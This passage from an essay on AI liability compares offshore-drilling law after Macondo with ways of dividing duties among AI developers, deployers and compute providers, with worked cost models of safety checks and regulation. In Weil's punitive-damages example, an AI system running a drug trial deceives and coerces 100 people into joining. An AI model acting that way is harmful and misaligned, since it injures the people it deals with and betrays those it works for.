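| Could it stop the work? | Yes, without asking BP | No | Yes, by cutting off the customer | Yes, down to a single answer |

The chip maker is the closest match for Cameron, since it usually sells its product and leaves others to run it. A cloud company keeps its machines and can switch them off, so it has more control than Cameron had. But when it only rents out chips, it has no one in the position of Transocean's drillers, who could read the pressure in the well. Barbier held Transocean at fault largely because its crew had information that should have made them act sooner. A cloud company is much closer to Transocean's position if it resells a model and filters its answers, or if it helps to design the customer's product, as Megan Garcia claimed Google had done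 when it supplied Character.AI with computing power.

Transocean owed cleanup costs because it could close the well, but applying that reasoning to every compute provider would be harsh, since a firm that only rents out chips may have no sign that anything is wrong. A fairer rule would require the provider to act once it receives a credible warning from the developer, a regulator or a victim. The rule could still require the provider to prepare by keeping a current contact for each large customer, knowing which machines that customer is using, and testing that it can shut them down.

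## One responsible firm or shared duties: the arguments and a worked model

The law could give each firm duties that match what it can see and do, such as requiring a compute provider to act on a credible warning. BSA, a software trade group, wants lawmakers to divide duties this way along the whole AI deployment chain. Offshore law instead makes one firm answerable for the whole job. The law professor Gabriel Weil would make AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause, however careful they had been. Which approach prevents the most harm depends largely on who can find a defect and who can afford to pay for the damage it causes.

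### Duties that fit the role

BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* distinguishes developers, deployers and "integrators", which build another firm's model into a product. Each sees only part of the chain, so BSA concludes that each should have only the duties its position allows it to carry out. A deployer, for instance, hears the complaints and can arrange for a person to review the results. Privacy law already divides duties this way between companies that decide how to use personal data and companies that process it on their instructions.

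Fitting duties to roles avoids pointless duties, such as making a developer check a supermarket's shortlists. But BSA treats each firm's ignorance as fixed, when firms could choose to remedy some of it. A developer could ask its customers what they are building, for example. Fitting duties to roles also leaves a gap when a job could belong to either of two firms. Either Anthropic or Irregular could have tested the internet connection before their hacking exercises, but apparently neither did.

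### One answerable firm

An offshore operator cannot escape its duties by blaming a contractor, so it has a reason to find out what its contractors are doing. Banks have a similar incentive. Norhashim says in *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, a report on a discussion held by the research programme AI Singapore, that regulators hold banks directly liable for failures and bias in their AI systems, and that this is prompting banks to negotiate specific terms with developers. A small recruitment firm would have less success negotiating, since a developer can refuse to change its standard terms.

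*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* opposes putting the whole burden on one firm. It cites Fraser and Suzor's argument that holding a firm accountable for a risk makes sense only if the firm knows about the risk and can control it. No firm in an AI chain knows about and can control the risks of the whole system. The paper would keep primary responsibility with the regulated business that uses the AI, such as a bank, and extend regulation to the developers and integrators that shape the risk. That is close to British offshore law, which gives each installation one duty holder but also gives contractors duties.

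### Strict liability for developers

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that developers take too many risks because other people bear much of the possible harm. The standard economic remedy is to make whoever creates a risk pay for it. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, where a person hit by the rubble can claim compensation even if the blasters took reasonable precautions.

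Weil prefers strict liability to negligence because negligence only pushes firms to adopt well-established precautions. Nobody yet knows how to make extremely capable systems reliably safe, so he wants developers to have a reason to look for new precautions. Also, under strict liability, courts would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field.

Ordinary damages cannot deter a developer from risking a catastrophe so large that it would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm. Weil would therefore add punitive damages for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion,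 or $2 billion. Split among the 100 victims, this gives each $20 million in punitive damages, in addition to $100,000 for the harm they suffered.

Weil concedes that US courts normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and that the chance of a catastrophe is hard to estimate. If the jury had put that chance at 2%, the bill would have been $20 billion. The scheme also fails if no smaller accident happens before the catastrophe. Weil would add compulsory insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer would then have to satisfy an insurer, or hold enough money itself, before releasing a model.

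Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* objects that American software has thrived partly because software developers are hard to sue, and that tort liability could halt this growth. Weil answers that strict liability would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise useful research directly. That argument holds only if courts set damages at about the right level, which will be hardest when the damages are for a catastrophe that did not happen.

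Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would also make developers liable without proof of carelessness. But in Weil's drug-trial example, "developers and deployers" pay together, and he does not say how they would split the cost. Even under strict liability, the firms in a chain would have to settle who checks what.

### The cheapest way to avoid the harm

American courts have often judged negligence by a test from Judge Learned Hand, under which a firm is at fault if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed that courts not make this calculation themselves. A court would ask only which party was better placed to compare the costs and act on the answer, and would make that party bear the loss. That party is usually called the "cheapest cost avoider".

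In the hiring example, the cheapest cost avoider is probably the developer if the original model is biased, and the supermarket if its managers set an absurd cut-off score. The principle can therefore make different firms responsible for different defects, which supports BSA's approach.

Drawing on the work of the economist Steven Shavell, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that when several firms can each reduce a harm, each must have something to lose or it will do too little. It argues that, at present, the person who approves an AI system's last step may be liable while the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not.

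However, a firm that bears only part of a loss may still take too little care. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies groups whose members share what they produce. If ten people share their output equally, a member whose extra work produces $100 receives only $10, so they have little reason to do it. Splitting a loss weakens the incentive to take care in the same way. The paper's remedy is an outsider who can set rewards and penalties that do not add up to what the team produced. For example, a government can fine two firms more in total than the harm cost.

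Li and Schnedler (2024) show in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* that making one person responsible can also work. In their model, a manager oversees a team whose project needs work from at least two people, and she sees only whether it succeeded. She does not want to punish anyone who was not to blame. If the team is jointly responsible and fails, she cannot tell who should have taken charge, so she punishes nobody. The members expect this and do nothing. Making one member responsible solves the problem, but only if the manager cannot blame anybody else. Otherwise she again has to guess who was at fault.

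UK nuclear law, which shields contractors from claims, fits this reasoning better than offshore law does. But a judge usually knows more than the manager in Li and Schnedler's model. Judge Barbier held a trial to establish who had done what at Macondo, and blamed three companies. When investigators can tell the firms' mistakes apart, there is less need to protect the other firms, though this is harder to do with a fine-tuned model than with cement and valves.

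The firm that the law holds responsible must also have enough money to pay for the harm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that a firm with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because it cannot lose more than it has. It may then take too little care, or start a business that is not worth the risk. It also has less reason to insure itself, because seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses it would never have had to bear.

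A legislature could require firms to hold a minimum amount of money or insurance. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) analyses this remedy. Such a rule can shut out small firms whose products are worth having. Compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful only when the insurer can see what precautions they take.

### A check that either firm could make

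Suppose the model developer and the recruitment firm can each check the hiring tool before launch, and each check costs $2,000. There is a 10% chance that the tool has a defect, which would cause a loss of $100,000. Each check catches 80% of defects. If the two checks are independent, the second catches 80% of the defects that the first missed, so together they catch 96%.

| Checks | Chance of an undetected defect | Expected loss | Cost of checking | Total expected cost |
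|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One | 2% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two | 0.4% | 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 |

One check is best. The second would cost 2 and reduce the expected loss by only 1.6.

Now suppose each firm bears half of any loss and must decide without knowing what the other will do. The table shows the developer's expected cost in each case. The recruitment firm faces the same choice with the same expected costs.

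| | Recruitment firm checks | Recruitment firm does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer checks | 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Developer does not check | 1 | 5 |

The developer should check if the recruitment firm won't, and should not if it will. Each firm would rather leave the job to the other. If they have no way to agree on who does it, there is one equilibrium in which both behave alike, meaning that neither could do better by changing its behaviour alone. Each firm checks with some probability *p*, which must make checking and not checking equally costly:

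2.2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 1*p* + 5(1 − *p*)

3 − 0.8*p* = 5 − 4*p*

*p* = 2 ÷ 3.2 = 0.625

The chance that neither firm checks is 0.375 × 0.375, or about 14%. The chance that both check is 0.625 × 0.625, or about 39%, which leaves about 47% for exactly one check. The total expected cost is therefore:

(0.1406 × 10) + (0.4688 × 4) + (0.3906 × 4.4) ≈ 5

If the law names the developer as the checker, the total cost falls to 4. The developer will check even if it still bears only half the loss, because checking costs it 3 and not checking costs it 5. The recruitment firm then pays only 1, so it could give the developer 1 so that each pays 2. The firms could reach the same result by telephone, so naming a checker matters most when they don't talk or when each assumes that the other has checked.

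Holmstrom's remedy, in which the government makes each firm pay the full 100 for a defect, would also help. Each firm would check with probability 0.9375, and the chance that neither firm checks would fall to about 0.4%. The total cost would be 4.375, still above 4 because both firms would usually pay for a check when one was enough.

Liability gives the named firm enough reason to check only if the firm has enough money to lose. Suppose it is liable for the whole loss but has assets of only *y*. Under strict liability, a check lowers its chance of losing those assets from 10% to 2%, which saves it 0.08*y* on average. The check costs 2, so it is worthwhile only if *y* is more than 25. Under negligence, a firm that has checked owes nothing, so the check saves it 0.1*y* on average and is worthwhile once *y* is more than 20. Shavell shows more generally that a firm that cannot pay in full has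 a stronger reason to take care under negligence than under strict liability.

Two checks are also better than one when the possible harm is large. The second check costs 2 and prevents 1.6% of the loss, so it is worth adding once the loss exceeds 125. With a loss of 1,000, the total cost is 22 with one check and 8 with two. In that case, a law that named one firm should require it to arrange both checks. The checks would have to be different enough to find different defects, because running the same test twice may add nothing.

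### When the named firm cannot inspect the system

Suppose the law makes the recruitment firm bear the whole loss, but the developer keeps its test results secret. Without those results, the recruitment firm's check catches only 10% of defects. The check would cost 2 and prevent an expected loss of 1, so the firm does not check. The developer does not check either, because it bears none of the loss. The total cost is 10. If the law forced the recruitment firm to check anyway, the total would rise to 11. Its check is worth making only if it catches more than 20% of defects.

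Splitting the loss equally works better here. If the developer knows that the recruitment firm has no useful check, it cannot count on anyone else to find the defect, so it spends 2 to save itself 4. The total cost is 4. Making the wrong firm responsible can therefore be worse than not naming a responsible firm at all.

A contract might solve the problem. A check by the developer would save the recruitment firm 8 and cost the developer 2, so both would gain if the firm paid the developer between 2 and 8 to do it. An offshore operator pays specialists for the same reason. But this works only if the recruitment firm can tell whether the developer did the check properly, and the developer is willing to bargain with a small customer. If either condition fails, the law has to give the developer a duty of its own or make it share what it knows, as the EU plans to do by requiring written agreements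 between the makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers.

The calculation favours BSA when the firms can find different defects. Suppose half the expected loss comes from the original model, which only the developer can check, and half from the fine-tuning, which only the recruitment firm can check. Each check costs 2 and reduces an expected loss of 5 by 80%, which saves 4, so both are worthwhile. The total cost is 6 if both firms check and 8 if only the developer does.

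Splitting every loss equally would not reliably produce both checks, because each firm would spend 2 on a check that saves it exactly 2. If each firm bore the whole loss from its own part of the product, it would have a good reason to check that part. A court could apply that rule only if it could tell which part had failed.

### When a weak rule reduces safety

The checking example leaves out how one firm's duties affect the other's effort. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a regulator, a developer and a "domain specialist" that, like the recruitment firm, adapts the developer's AI model for a particular use. The regulator announces minimum safety levels for one or both firms. The firms agree on how to share the revenue, and the developer then chooses how safe to make its AI model. The specialist can raise that level of safety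 but not lower it. Either firm can walk away if it would lose money.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number and revenue equals the final level of safety, so customers pay more for a safer product. A firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement is more expensive. The table applies Laufer and colleagues' formulas to firms that always split the revenue equally.

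| Minimum safety level | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25, for a total safety level of 0.50. If the developer did nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and both would earn less revenue. Once the specialist must reach 0.49, the developer can stop spending on safety because the specialist has to do all the work or leave the market. The specialist then makes almost no profit, and safety falls slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the specialist alone reduces safety. For example, a minimum of 0.38 would cut it from 0.50 to 0.38.

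When the firms bargain for the greatest joint profit, as in Laufer and colleagues' own worked example, the developer's share of the revenue rises to about 88% and the specialist's profit falls to zero. The final level is again 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule for the specialist alone will backfire however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets some. They also found backfiring in simulations of 49,686 versions of a game in which firms choose both safety and performance.

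Suitable minimum levels of safety investment for both firms make the product safer and both firms richer. Each firm would like to invest more if it could be sure the other would too, but neither can trust the other's promise. A legal minimum provides that assurance, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

The warning applies only to weak rules. A minimum above the safety level the firms would reach on their own cannot reduce safety as long as they stay in the market. The model also assumes that customers pay for safety. That is doubtful for a hiring tool, because the supermarket buys the tool but the applicants suffer from its bias. If the market hardly protects applicants from bias, even a modest rule for the recruitment firm would help.

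Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled one developer and several competing customers, such as travel agencies that all use the same chatbot. Minimum standards for either the developer or its customers did not backfire by reducing total investment in safety, though strict ones could drive firms out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simplified costs and their treatment of competition and bargaining. The order of events may also matter. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree on their shares before the developer does any work, so a developer that cuts back on safety keeps its share. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests first and then negotiates its fees, so it earns less if its AI is less safe.

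In Tsoy's model, the developer may still spend too little on safety, because its safety work benefits every customer but it cannot recover the full value through its fees. Tsoy considers only fairly minor failures, such as a travel chatbot giving bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophes.

### How far the offshore comparison holds

A well has one operator and a known location, while one AI model may serve thousands of customers in different industries. The model's developer could not write a safety case for every product built on it, but the law could name a duty holder for each product, as Britain does for each offshore installation. A closer parallel is the way Britain divides duties between the owner of a mobile drilling rig and the oil company that hires it. A developer could be answerable for its model, and the recruitment firm for the hiring tool. The parallel is imperfect because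 a rig owner has its own crew on board and usually drills for one customer at a time.

Having many customers also strengthens the case for giving the developer some of the duties. If 1,000 customers each spent 2 looking for the same defect in the same model, they would spend 2,000 in total. If the developer could find the defect for 500, that would save 1,500. The developer would also be able to look inside the model.

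Another difference is that a developer can change its model after customers have built products on it. Suppose the recruitment firm's single check is worth making, but the developer updates the model every month and each update needs a new check. The firm would spend 24 a year on checks to reduce an expected loss of 10. Developers could ease this burden by testing each update themselves and keeping the old version available until customers have tested the new one. An agent's behaviour can also drift as it accumulates interactions, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, so a check before launch may not be enough even if the model is never updated.

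The power to update a model also has advantages, because a developer can sometimes correct a fault for all its customers at once. Norhashim reports the view that developers are often best placed to make such system-wide changes. That supports giving them a continuing duty to watch for faults and fix them. Such a duty would suit a cement supplier much less well, since nobody could replace the cement at the bottom of the Macondo well once gas was rising through it.

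Engineers also understand wells better than anyone understands the most capable AI models. The drilling experts at the Macondo trial, for example, agreed on what an unclear pressure test meant. Weil argues that no rules a regulator could write, short of a ban, would ensure the safety of extremely capable AI. He therefore rejects the US nuclear industry's combination of detailed regulation and capped liability. A safety case partly answers this objection because the firm, rather than the regulator, has to explain why its system is safe. A developer that could not explain this would have to wait, perhaps for a long time. The recruitment firm would find this easier because it can measure how its tool scores older and younger applicants.

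The firms that run AI products may also be much poorer than oil companies. BP could pay tens of billions of dollars after Macondo, while Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. If the law held only the deployer liable, victims would often have nobody able to compensate them. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to sell it. The law could also make the developer pay whatever the deployer could not, though some developers might then refuse to serve small firms.
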